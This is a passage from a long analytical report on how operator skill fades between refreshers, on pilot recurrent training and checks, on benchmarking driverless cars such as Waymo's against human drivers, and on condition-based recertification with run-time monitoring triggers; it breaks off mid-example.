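As an invented example, suppose a machine hands over once in 100,000 hours (λ = 0.00001 per hour), r0 is 0.99, m is 0.80 and τ is 12 months. Just after a refresher, a session that brings the operator back to r0, the accident rate is one per 10 million hours. Six months later, r has dropped to about 0.92 and the rate is 8.5 times as high. After a year, r is 0.87 and the rate is 13 times as high.

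Handovers can come at any point between refreshers, so the average matters more than the peak. If refreshers come every T months, the average chance of failing to recover is

(1 − m) − (r0 − m)(τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ))

With a six-month interval this is 0.20 − 0.19 × 0.787, or about 0.05. That is five times the starting value of 0.01, and means one accident in about 2 million hours. With a 12-month interval it is about 0.08, eight times the starting value.

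The table gives the average accident rate as a multiple of the rate just after a refresher, for three speeds of fading.

| Interval between refreshers | Fast fading (τ = 3 months) | Medium (τ = 12 months) | Slow (τ = 5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 11.8 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 15.3 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| 36 months | 18.4 | 14.0 | 5.7 |

Halving the interval from 12 months to six cuts accidents by 37% when skill fades at a medium rate, but by only 23% when it fades fast, because the operator's skill is still near its floor for most of the six months. When skill fades slowly, the cut is 31%, but the accident rate was already fairly low. No single interval therefore suits every skill, and an authority that doesn't know τ can't tell whether six months is strict or lax.

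In the measurements from the previous section, people who stopped using a newly learned movement skill lost half their gain in about 6.5 to 13 months. If the loss followed this curve, τ would be roughly 9 to 19 months, but skill loss in experienced operators may not follow it.

The floor m, the level at which skill settles with an operator's everyday practice, also matters. If everyday practice raised m from 0.80 to 0.95, yearly refreshers would keep the average rate at 2.5 times the starting value. With m still at 0.80, refreshers every three months would keep it at 3.2 times. In this example, raising the floor through everyday practice reduces the average rate more than adding three refreshers a year does.

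### What the model leaves out

The model uses one r for the whole workforce, although the weakest operators account for much of the risk. It also uses one τ for everything an operator knows, but thinking skills seem to fade faster than physical ones, so a realistic version would need a separate curve for each.

People also tend to relearn a forgotten skill faster than they first learned it, and may forget it more slowly afterwards. τ could then lengthen with each refresher, and intervals could safely grow for operators who have had many refreshers. But pilots know when their next check is due and can prepare for it. An examiner who measures r after a pilot has spent a week with the manuals will overestimate what it was a month earlier.

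The calculation's largest simplification is its assumption that each refresher restores the operator completely. If a session recovers only half of what the operator has lost, then with six-monthly sessions and the same invented numbers, the average rate settles at about nine times the starting value. That is worse than with a complete refresher once a year, so a programme could double the number of checks and still end up with a higher average rate if each check did less.

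### Is a test the same as practice?

A pure test measures skill without changing it, so a pilot who passes keeps losing skill afterward. The test helps only by finding pilots who have dropped below the standard so that the airline can retrain them, and pilots who barely pass get no benefit.

Real tests are also a form of practice. In 2006 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students either re-read a passage or try to recall it, and those who tried to recall it remembered more a week later. Charlotte Kromann and colleagues reported a similar result in 2009 for resuscitation, a skill closer to a pilot's. Medical students did better two weeks after a course if they had spent its last half hour on a test instead of further practice.

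Two weeks is much shorter than six months, though, and a proficiency check has to cover many manoeuvres in a few hours. A pilot who gets everything right the first time may fly a single-engine approach just once and not again until the next check, while one who makes a mistake can get coaching and another attempt. The weaker pilot may therefore leave with more practice. This is a sensible use of simulator time, but it means that how much skill a check restores depends on the examiner and on what goes wrong.

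*Lost Skills* (Pierobon, 2021), an article for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, reports that EASA describes practising and testing set manoeuvres in a simulator as one way to retain competence. EASA also told Pierobon that it supported an international study group to collect data on manual flying and verify that the safety standards were effective, which suggests that authorities did not already have this evidence.

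### Do checks find and repair decline?

A direct test of whether re-testing keeps pilots competent would measure the same pilots, without warning, just before a check, just after it and some months later. None of the studies described here did that. The CAA's 2017 review of training research listed the effectiveness of courses over a pilot's career as a gap in the evidence. Its researchers found many studies that documented a weakness in pilots and recommended training, but few that described what the training should be.

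Accidents show that a pilot can pass checks and still lack a skill. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* cites the 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 near Buffalo, New York, as an example of errors that persist despite extensive simulator training. When the aircraft warned of a stall, the captain pulled the nose up, the opposite of what pilots learn to do, and 50 people died. He had failed several checks over the years and passed them on later attempts. The NTSB concluded that his weaknesses in basic aircraft control had never been properly identified and addressed. One case can't show how often this happens, because investigators don't examine the flights of pilots whose checks worked.

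Pass rates are hard to interpret too. Michael Varney, whose company Salient helps airlines with their training, reported that one airline's check failures fell from 3.4% to 0.4% after it adopted the newer approach described below, according to trade publisher Halldale's *EBT Review Reveals What Really Works in Pilot Training* (2025). The fall was immediate, and pilots can't have improved that much overnight, so most of it probably reflects a change in how the airline ran or graded the check. One of Salient's customers worried that it must be doing something wrong because nobody was failing any more. Varney answered that this was the point, and it may be, but a check that had stopped detecting anything would also produce a failure rate near zero.

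### The trouble with rehearsed scenarios

Most checks use manoeuvres that pilots know in advance. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guide for airlines, warns that many of the exercises pilots must fly by hand are well known and repetitive, and may not measure skill outside those exercises. It gives the example of the hand-flown approach on one engine, the main manual item in the American and European checks.

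The guide suggests longer and less scripted tests. In a test of a visual approach, the pilot should start during the descent, plan the approach, manage speed and height, and deal with changes from air traffic control. An airline can't judge proficiency by watching only the last few miles, with the aircraft already set up to land. For a runaway trim, the failure Boeing expected 737 MAX crews to recognise, the FAA recommends starting when the trim begins to move and ending with the landing. An exercise that stopped once the crew had completed the memorised steps would leave out much of what the Ethiopian Airlines crew faced after they apparently used the cutout switches.

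Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, tested whether less predictable practice helps. Twenty airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulator that behaved like a light twin-engined aircraft, which few of them knew well. Ten practised the same failures repeatedly and knew what was coming. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the types of failure, varied details such as the wind and which engine failed, and at first said only that something would go wrong.

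The pilots then faced a surprise at a different airport. The right engine gradually lost power after they began their take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four others in the predictable group lost control in the air. The groups did equally well on a surprise unrelated to the practice and on a test of basic handling, so the varied group probably hadn't just been better or calmer pilots to begin with.

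The varied group looked worse during practice because they took longer to identify the failures. An examiner who watched only those sessions might have preferred the pilots who later crashed. The study was small, the practice was short and the surprise followed soon after, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. It does suggest that r0 depends on the kind of refresher, so two airlines could both retrain their pilots every six months and restore them to quite different levels.

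### Evidence-based training

Aviation's main response to rehearsed checks is evidence-based training, in which safety data determine what pilots practise. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) published its manual on the method in 2013. A Flight Safety Foundation commentary criticised training until then as "trapped in the 1960s" and focused on the threats of that era. Robeck (2014) reports in *Evidence-Based Training* that the evidence behind the method included data from more than 3 million flights, cockpit observations of over 9,000 flights, accident reports and studies of skill decay.

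The UK CAA's *ORO.FC.231 Evidence-based training* lets an airline replace its ordinary recurrent checks with an approved programme of at least six modules over three years. Each pilot completes at least two modules a year. A module starts with an evaluation, in which the crew flies a realistic trip while an instructor grades their competencies, such as decision-making and manual control. In the training that follows, pilots practise set manoeuvres until they are proficient and fly another realistic trip, which the instructor uses to work on weaknesses found in the evaluation.

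Pilots cannot rehearse every failure, so the programme also groups demanding malfunctions by how urgent and complex they are, how far they impair control, whether they disable instruments, and how much work their consequences create. A pilot who manages one malfunction in a group counts as proficient in the others. This is efficient, but it resembles Boeing's assumption that crews would treat an MCAS fault as a runaway stabiliser.

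To complete a module, a pilot must reach a minimum standard in every competency the instructor observes, so pilots are still tested. Sofema Aviation Services (2021), a training company, describes the aim as more learning and less formal checking. In the model, each session should restore more skill, though the interval is still about six months.

The evidence behind the training topics is supposed to be updated. IATA's *Data Report for Evidence-Based Training Amendment* (2021), from the airlines' trade association, compared the original topics with data from 2010 to 2020 and found that most of the priorities still held. It recommended a few changes, such as more frequent training on wind shear (a sudden change in wind speed or direction) for the newest generation of jets. The review took three years, which is quick for aviation regulation but slow if pilots' skills can change within months.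 Airlines can adjust training faster using their own data. Slides from EASA (2021) show an airline combining the general topics with its pilots' grades, safety reports and flight data.

Salient's figures, which cover 8,000 pilots, are the most optimistic evidence that this works. One airline had 65 to 70% fewer runway safety incidents within three years of adopting the method. Incidents on real flights are a much better measure than failures in checks, but the report gives no comparison with similar airlines, and Salient sells services to these airlines. Varney acknowledged that instructors were not fully confident in grading skills such as decision-making, and that some airlines partly returned to the old style of checking within two or three years. The British rule requires airlines to show that their instructors grade alike, which is necessary to tell a decline in pilots' skills from a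 change in grading.

### Practice on ordinary flights

Two sessions a year can't provide much practice, however good they are. An airline can also raise m by letting pilots fly by hand on normal flights. The FAA guide advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand for the whole departure and arrival, at least periodically, and potentially for an entire flight. It also recommends that they practise with different combinations of the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight director switched off. The captain decides when, taking account of weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The guide also advises airlines to make sure that long-haul pilots get regular time at the controls.

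The FAA also advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. That seems wise given how little anyone knows about τ and m. But the guide therefore sets no minimum, and it is not binding.

EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a revised safety bulletin, is more cautious. It reports that some European airlines require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. EASA encourages hand-flying in training and, "when feasible", on normal flights. It notes that the FAA allows for extensive manual flight, and EASA says airlines should first assess carefully when pilots can practise with passengers on board. Its recommendations are voluntary too, and it did not think the problem serious enough for a mandatory safety directive.

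Hand-flying practice helps only on the rare flight where the automation fails, but it may add risk to every flight where pilots practise. In the invented example, raising m from 0.80 to 0.95 with yearly refreshers would prevent one accident in about 1.8 million flight hours, so practice would be worthwhile only if it caused fewer accidents than that. Choosing a clear day and a quiet airport should keep the added risk small, but an instructor at a training company told Pierobon that some airlines restrict hand-flying because of past incidents attributed to it.

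### What airlines know about their pilots

Sunjoo Advani, who runs an aviation consultancy, and Kathy Abbott of the FAA surveyed airlines about manual flying. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) gives the number of airlines as both 22 and 23. Thirty per cent, or about seven airlines, admitted they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots fly by hand. About 17% trained manual flying only in simulators, while all the European airlines said they used both simulators and normal flights. The respondents were heads of training, training managers and chief pilots, who have some reason to present their airlines well. With so few airlines, each answer moves the result by more than four percentage points.

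Advani also described a separate analysis of flight data from one large airline outside Europe. After disconnecting the autopilot on approach, 25 to 30% of its pilots began using significant rudder, though large jets normally need very little in that situation. The landings weren't necessarily bad, so a count of hard landings could have missed the problem. Advani also told of a senior examiner who had trouble flying straight and level in a simulator with the flight computers' assistance switched off. This is an anecdote, but it is troubling because examiners set the standard for other pilots.

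### Fixed dates or flight data?

Airliners record hundreds of measurements on every flight, and many airlines use flight data monitoring software to find unusual events, such as a steep descent close to the ground. In principle, an airline could use this data to decide when each pilot needs retraining, instead of calling everyone in every six months. A pilot whose approaches were getting less precise would return to the simulator sooner than one who flew well. EASA already recommends that airlines use flight data to watch for changes in how precisely pilots fly, and adjust their policies and training.

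Re-testing on fixed dates treats everyone the same, so being sent to the simulator doesn't imply poor performance. Nobody has to agree on a threshold for re-testing either. Scheduled tests also cover skills that pilots never use on ordinary flights. The airline could have learned almost nothing from flight data about how its pilots would respond to a runaway stabiliser.

Pilots might also change their behaviour to avoid triggering a check. One of Advani's respondents wrote that pilots' fear of showing up in flight data is "quite high", which limits their hand-flying because they don't want to look like "the bad guys". If flagged deviations led to a compulsory check, the easiest way to avoid one would be to leave the autopilot on. Those pilots' data would show fewer deviations while they lost the skill that the airline was trying to protect.

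Protecting the data may reduce this fear. The British rule on evidence-based training requires airlines to have procedures for protecting training data. Even so, a trigger for an individual pilot has to identify that pilot to somebody. Advani found that safety departments usually hold the flight data and may tell the training department that there are too many hard landings without being able to explain why.

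An airline could also trigger training by lack of practice rather than by errors, counting each pilot's hand-flown approaches and offering a simulator session to anyone below some number. Pilots who avoided hand-flying would then get a session sooner. Some might be tempted to fly by hand in poor conditions to keep their count up, which is presumably one reason the FAA dislikes quotas, but the temptation should be weak if the session is practice with no pass mark. Airlines would still need fixed checks, because a count doesn't measure how well anyone flew.

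### The case against more re-testing

Extra sessions are expensive. An airline with 5,000 pilots that added one four-hour session a year for each crew of two would need 10,000 more simulator hours a year, and one simulator running day and night provides 8,760. The airline would also lose at least a day of flying from each pilot. Petitt (2018), in *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft*, points out that managers have a financial duty to the airline, and that if they measure safety by the absence of accidents, they have no numbers to justify better training. Airlines have used the flexibility of the Advanced Qualification Program to shorten their training.

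If total training time doesn't grow, a new exercise has to replace an old one. NASA researchers who studied airlines' emergency training heard this from nearly everyone they visited. More hand-flying could mean less practice with fires or smoke in the cabin, and the accident rate might not improve.

One reply is that incidents are expensive too. Halldale's *Why Airline Training Has Become a Balance-Sheet Issue* estimates that an airline with about 250 aircraft could lose €75 million or more a year from eight to ten serious incidents. The article promotes closer monitoring of pilots' skills. Its estimate supports more training only to the extent that training would prevent those incidents. A stronger reply is that sessions can improve without getting longer. Landman and colleagues gave both groups about the same simulator time.

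Tests also give wrong results. In an invented example, 50 of an airline's 1,000 pilots have fallen below the standard, and a check fails 90% of them but also 5% of the competent pilots. The check would catch 45 weak pilots and fail about 48 competent ones, so more than half of the failures would be errors. A competent pilot who took it twice a year would have almost a 10% chance of at least one wrong failure. If failing threatened a pilot's career, pilots and their unions would have good reason to resist more frequent checks.

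The harm is much smaller if a failure leads only to more practice. But letting pilots try again also lets more weak pilots pass. A pilot with a 10% chance of passing each attempt has a 19% chance of passing within two attempts, and a higher chance within three. The Colgan captain's record suggests that examiners should look at a pilot's failures together, even if the pilot eventually passed each test.

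### Designing out the rare skill

Critics of re-testing can also argue that if people inevitably lose skills they rarely use, engineers should instead build machines that don't need those skills. Flight envelope protection does this in part by stopping pilots from stalling or overbanking the aircraft. Newer systems can make the aircraft descend automatically in an emergency or warn of a runway overrun. EASA told Pierobon that such systems had brought a significant improvement in safety.

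The formula partly supports the argument. If a redesign cut handovers tenfold and the operators never trained for them again, leaving r at its floor of 0.80, the accident rate in the invented example would be twice its starting value. With the old design and refreshers every six months, it would be five times the starting value. A designer can also raise r directly, for instance by making the warning clearer or giving the operator more time.

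But by Bainbridge's argument, the handovers that remain may be the hardest. If untrained operators recovered from those only half the time, the accident rate would be five times the starting value, and the redesign would be no better than refreshers. Protections also tend to disappear when the sensors they rely on fail. In 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers dropped the protection that normally kept the pilots from stalling the aircraft. The crew then stalled it, and all 228 people on board died.

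According to the FAA guide, pilots need manual skill whatever automatic equipment the aircraft has. That is hard to dispute for airliners already in service, many of which will fly for decades with the same handovers from automation to pilot. An authority could reasonably accept less training for a new design if its manufacturer showed that the remaining handovers were rarer and no harder.

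## What if the human is only the standard the machine is measured against?

A driverless taxi has no driver whose skills could fade, but an authority still has to decide how safely it must drive, and the standard is usually a human driver. UN Regulation No. 185 and the British authorisation process both require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. If human driving changes, that requirement could change too, while the vehicle stays the same.

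### "Careful and competent" in British law

British courts already judge motorists against a competent and careful driver. Someone who falls below that standard commits careless driving, and someone who falls far below it may be guilty of dangerous driving. The test is based on conduct, not on how often anybody crashes.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends the standard to machines. The government must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles, under which a vehicle should, for instance, obey traffic law, keep control when something unexpected happens and take care around pedestrians and cyclists.

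The government rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results and crash figures come too late to help a minister judge a vehicle that isn't yet on the road. The decision is reasonable for a first approval, but without a figure it will be harder to notice if the standard falls.

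In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that automated vehicles could meet this one. In government-commissioned workshops, reported in *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, participants accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's.

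Under the tenth principle, any human data used for comparison should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Someone who has hardly driven for five years can meet all three criteria, so skill fade could still lower the standard.

### The model drivers in UN Regulation No. 157

Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, quantifies the phrase "competent and careful human driver". Some of its rules are fixed. For example, according to the text on Lexploria, a legal research website, a car travelling at 60 km/h must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. Where no specific rule applies, the car must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

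The regulation offers two models as guidance on what such a driver could do. They cover three motorway situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead brakes hard, or the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle. In both models, the driver brakes but never swerves.

| | Performance model 1 | Performance model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, then 0.75 seconds before braking starts | 0.75 seconds |
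| Braking | Nothing at first, then full braking of 7.6 m/s², reached in 0.6 seconds | In proportion to the danger: up to 4 m/s² if the gap is too short, up to 6 m/s² if a crash is close |

Engineers simulate how a model driver would respond to a situation with given speeds and a given gap. If the model driver avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable and the machine must avoid it too. If the model driver crashes, the machine only has to make the impact less severe.

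Suppose a car is doing 60 km/h when a vehicle doing 40 km/h cuts in front of it. Under the first model, the gap shrinks by 6.4 metres before braking begins and by another 3.6 metres before the speeds match, so the model driver needs a gap of about 10 metres to avoid a crash. A machine that hits the other vehicle after a cut-in at 12 metres fails, while one that hits it after a cut-in at 8 metres could still pass. If the model driver reacted half a second more slowly, it would need almost 13 metres, and the crash at 12 metres would become excusable.

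The reaction times in the regulation stay the same until governments amend it, so this standard doesn't drift as real drivers change, but it may be wrong. The first model's all-or-nothing braking leaves out the way good drivers anticipate trouble and ease off early. The second model partly corrects this. Researchers who compared both models with real drivers in dangerous situations found that neither performed like a competent and careful driver.

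The draft guidance for Regulation 185, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, takes a looser approach. It treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept, and each manufacturer explains how it defines and applies it. A manufacturer may use a reference driver, a list of behaviours or both. Two vehicles approved ten years apart could therefore meet the same requirement by quite different measures.

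### Three yardsticks

An authority could compare a machine with the average driver, with a competent and attentive driver, or with a fixed level of risk, such as a stated number of crashes per million miles. The average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or texting.

In an invented example, attentive drivers cover 90% of all miles and have one injury crash per million miles. Impaired or distracted drivers cover the other 10% and have six per million miles. The average is 1.5. If the impaired or distracted share halves, the average falls to 1.25, although no attentive driver has improved. If the attentive drivers instead lose practice and their rate rises to 1.2, the average rises to 1.68. An authority that sees only the average can't tell whether drivers' skill has changed or the share of impaired and distracted driving has.

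A fixed risk limit avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose the number, and human performance is the obvious place to start. The FAA's limit for catastrophic failures came from the accident rate of the 1960s, and it doesn't change with how well pilots fly.

### A constant machine and a changing human rate

Suppose an authority requires driverless cars to have fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver, who has 1.5 per million miles in the first year. Car A has 1.0 and car B has 1.6, and neither car ever changes.

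| Year | Human rate if it falls 4% a year | Car A (1.0) | Human rate if it rises 1% a year | Car B (1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | Passes | 1.50 | Fails |
| 6 | 1.17 | Passes | 1.59 | Fails |
| 12 | 0.92 | Fails | 1.69 | Passes |

Car A first fails in year 10, perhaps because more human-driven cars have automatic emergency braking. Car B first passes in year 7, although it has not improved. With a fixed limit of 1.2, car A would always pass and car B would always fail.

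The British government is aiming for a much faster fall than 4% a year. It wants 65% fewer people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 2035 than in 2022 to 2024. If it succeeded and traffic stayed the same, a vehicle that caused these casualties at half today's average rate would have a rate about 43% higher than the new average.

### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

The newest large comparison comes from Waymo, a US robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's own staff do the analysis, but they use crash reports that federal rules require the company to file, and anyone can download the data. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

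| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

To get the human rate, Waymo's researchers count the passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in the same counties and divide by the miles people drove there. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Counting vehicles instead of crashes matters because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so a company that compared its own crashed vehicles with the crash rate would look less safe than it was.

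Waymo compares its cars with the average driver to measure its effect on current road safety. For some other work, including judging whether its software is ready, it compares them with a simulated driver who is sober and watching the hazard. Nobody records how many miles people drive in that state, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. They found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile over its first 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024. They also warn that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a fleet safe, since the human average includes aggressive and impaired drivers.

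Both comparisons combine many versions of Waymo's software. They are good evidence that the service has been safer than the average driver, but they don't show how one frozen version would fare as human driving changed.

### Which crashes count

Until June 2025, US companies had to report even trivial contact with a driverless vehicle, while people often don't tell the police about a dented bumper. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each report to judge whether a reasonable person would have gone to the police. They found 372 driverless Waymo crashes on public roads and judged that 64 were definitely or possibly reportable. Counting those 64 gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Counting all 372 would give about 7.4, making Waymo's crash rate look nearly twice that of human drivers.

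The human crash rate needs a correction too. Waymo's researchers assume that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes and raise the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. A national estimate may also be wrong for a particular city. California's police data systematically miss minor crashes, which is why Waymo (2025) stopped displaying its comparison of police-reported crashes. Teoh and colleagues found only a 35% advantage in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix.

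Towing can also mislead as a measure of crash severity, though it seems objective. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed federal reports on 2,450 crashes involving automated vehicles from many companies. Tow trucks removed only the automated vehicle after 791 of them and the other vehicle after 159, even though the automated vehicle was more often the one hit while standing still. Fleet companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. If any tow makes a crash count as serious, sideswipes between vehicles going the same way make up 2.2 times as large a share of serious driverless crashes as of serious human ones. If only a tow of the other vehicle counts, their share of serious driverless crashes is about a third of their share of serious human ones.

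Driverless cars also often travel empty. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human-driven crashes hurt somebody. Fewer injuries are a real benefit, but those avoided because nobody was on board aren't evidence of better driving. Waymo's airbag figures avoid this problem because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

### Which roads, which hours and which year

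Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would lower the human rate. Teoh and colleagues report that 22% of human crashes in the areas they studied happened on freeways. If, for illustration, freeways carried 40% of the miles, the human rate would be about 3.1 on all roads, compared with 4.06 without freeways. A robotaxi that stayed on city streets would then be measured against a standard set partly on easier roads.

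Location affects the comparison even without freeways. The human benchmark Waymo uses for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86, but they are 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles.

People crash more at night, when Waymo does a relatively large share of its driving. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found that human drivers driving in the same places and at the same hours as the fleet would have crash rates 1.41 to 1.71 times the overall average. Matching the hours is fair for estimating what would happen without Waymo. But part of the night-time risk presumably comes from drunk drivers, so the adjustment is less suitable for comparing Waymo with a careful and competent driver.

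Human data also arrive late. Scanlon and colleagues compared driverless miles up to September 2025 with human driving in 2023, the latest year with complete records. In files released in September 2025, Waymo compared its driving from September 2020 to June 2025 with human data from 2022.

Changing the benchmark year can change how the machine compares with human drivers, for reasons that have little to do with driving. Between 2023 and 2024, the human crash rate that Teoh and colleagues calculated for Phoenix rose from 4.56 to 5.55 per million miles, although the number of crashes fell slightly. Recorded mileage had dropped by almost a fifth, which they think may be a data error or a change in reporting. In San Francisco, recorded mileage rose sharply and the human rate fell from 2.72 to 2.03. Waymo's 2024 rate there was 1.41, which is 31% below the human rate for 2024 but 48% below the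 rate for 2023.

### Should the yardstick move after approval?

Manufacturers have a good case for keeping the standard that applied on the day of approval. They design a car years before selling it, so they need to know the standard in advance. If the standard rose as human drivers improved, they couldn't easily fit better sensors to thousands of cars already on the road, and owners would lose something they had bought in good faith. Aviation mostly provides this kind of certainty, since an unchanged type certificate keeps its original standards.

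A standard that changed with human performance would also carry over every fault in the human data. If an authority had updated its standard each year using the IIHS figures, it would have relaxed it by about a fifth in Phoenix in 2024 and tightened it by a quarter in San Francisco. Jonathan Adkins, who heads a US association of state road safety offices, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that authorities should judge the technology on consistent data from millions of miles. An annual benchmark for one city may not meet that test.

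Legal certainty for manufacturers does little for the people their cars might hit, and a standard fixed at approval could govern cars for well over a decade. Technical progress also changes what counts as an acceptable crash. If ordinary new cars brake automatically for a child in the road, it is hard to defend an old driverless car that doesn't. In its headline on the IIHS study, Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard far too low to begin with. Legal certainty has limits in aviation too. The FAA ordered manufacturers to review the fuel tanks of airliners approved decades earlier.

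The fairness argument is weaker when a software update is enough to meet a higher standard, because the manufacturer then has little to complain about except the cost of development and testing. If the improvement needs a new sensor, the argument is stronger and a long transition period would be sensible.

The reason the human crash rate fell also matters. If fewer people drive drunk, the average improves, but this doesn't show that a machine could do better, since alcohol never affected its driving. If human-driven cars crash less because of better braking systems, manufacturers could presumably use those systems in driverless cars too. This is a reason to compare machines with an attentive driver in a current car, even though that driver's crash rate is harder to estimate than the average.

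But withdrawing an approval could do harm. Passengers who lose a driverless taxi will often travel in a car with a human driver instead. If the taxi falls short of the attentive driver but is safer than the average one, removing it would probably increase crashes. Waymo makes a related argument about launching new vehicles, citing a model by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In that model, introducing automated cars when they are slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

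An authority could therefore apply the current standard to new approvals, require existing vehicles to meet it where an update makes that practical, and withdraw only vehicles that make the roads more dangerous. British law already points partly in this direction. Because the act's second aim compares road safety with what it would otherwise be, the yearly report on the fleet should account for improvements in human driving. In year 12 of the example, car A could still match a careful and competent driver but no longer make the roads safer. The draft principles don't specify what the government should do in that case.

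### If people drive worse, should the bar fall?

Suppose people lose practice because their cars do most of the driving, and the average crash rate rises. The argument for lowering the standard is that the machine only has to improve on the drivers it replaces. In year 12 of the example, car B would have about 5% fewer crashes than the average driver. If no better vehicle were available, keeping car B off the road would lead to more injuries.

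But a car that just met the original bar of 1.5 would have 11% fewer crashes than the average driver. Manufacturers would have been building to that bar for years, so cars better than car B would probably exist. Lowering the bar would remove a reason to make such cars. If drivers had lost practice because of automation, manufacturers would also benefit from a decline their own products had helped cause.

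The law doesn't usually lower the standard of care for inexperienced people. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the same standard as a competent and experienced one. The case didn't involve a general decline in skill, and if everybody drove worse, judges might come to expect less of a competent driver. But injured people would be no better off, so the reason for keeping the standard up would remain.

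The standard should therefore not fall, and the simplest way to prevent that is to record the human rate at the first approval and treat it as a minimum. An authority could still raise the standard as human driving improved. Manufacturers could reasonably object that the standard could only get stricter. An error in the data, such as a wrong figure for San Francisco's 2024 mileage, could also make it permanently too strict. The authority would need to average several years of human data and be willing to correct mistakes.

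## How would continuous or condition-based recertification work?

In condition-based recertification, a measured change, rather than a set date, triggers a reassessment. For example, an authority could record the human crash rate when it approves a driverless car and reopen the approval when that rate changes. Airlines already maintain many parts this way, replacing them when an inspection shows wear instead of after a set number of flights. Researchers have proposed something similar for whole approvals, mostly for machines that use AI, under names such as "dynamic certification" and "continuous assurance".

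### From an assumption to a trigger

The proposals differ in detail, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. List the assumptions on which the safety case depends.
2. For each one, choose an indicator, which is something measurable that would change if the assumption stopped being true.
3. Set a threshold for the indicator and a period over which to measure it.
4. Collect the data while the machine is in service, and make somebody responsible for reviewing it.
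5. Decide in advance what a breach triggers, such as an investigation, narrower use, a reassessment of the safety case or suspension.

*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) describes how to derive indicators from the safety case. For each claim in the case, the company identifies what could happen in service that would defeat the claim, then monitors for evidence that it has happened. Companies often choose indicators from whatever data the machine produces instead, or leave the choice to engineers' judgement. The table gives part of the paper's example, the software that detects objects for a self-driving car.

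| Claim in the safety case | What would defeat it | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its safety requirement | It performs worse in service | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | More than 10% above the rate in tests |
| The tests cover the real operating conditions | Conditions differ from those predicted | Light, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range of the test data |
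| The test vehicle represents the real one | Somebody changes the vehicle | Reports of changes | Notice of a modification |
| Engineers developed the detector properly | The software has changed since then | Software version | A version nobody approved |

After a breach, the company finds every part of the safety case that depends on the indicator. It may show that the case still holds, for instance because other sensors picked up the pedestrians the detector missed. Otherwise it has to act, perhaps by lowering the cars' speed, keeping them out of some conditions or grounding the fleet. The 10% trigger in the example is still within the safety requirement, so a breach is an early warning.

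The method gives a reason for each indicator, but the data may be hard to get. A car can't report pedestrians it failed to detect, so somebody has to find them by comparing sensors or reviewing recordings. Even when 100 misses are expected across a fleet in a given period, chance alone would put the count above 110 about one time in seven. The company also judges its own rebuttals unless an authority checks them.

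### An example with recent manual practice

The same steps work for an assumption about people. In an invented example, an airliner's autopilot disconnects unexpectedly once in 100,000 flight hours. The claim in the safety case is that these disconnections cause no more than one accident in 2 million hours, which is true only if pilots recover at least 95% of the time.

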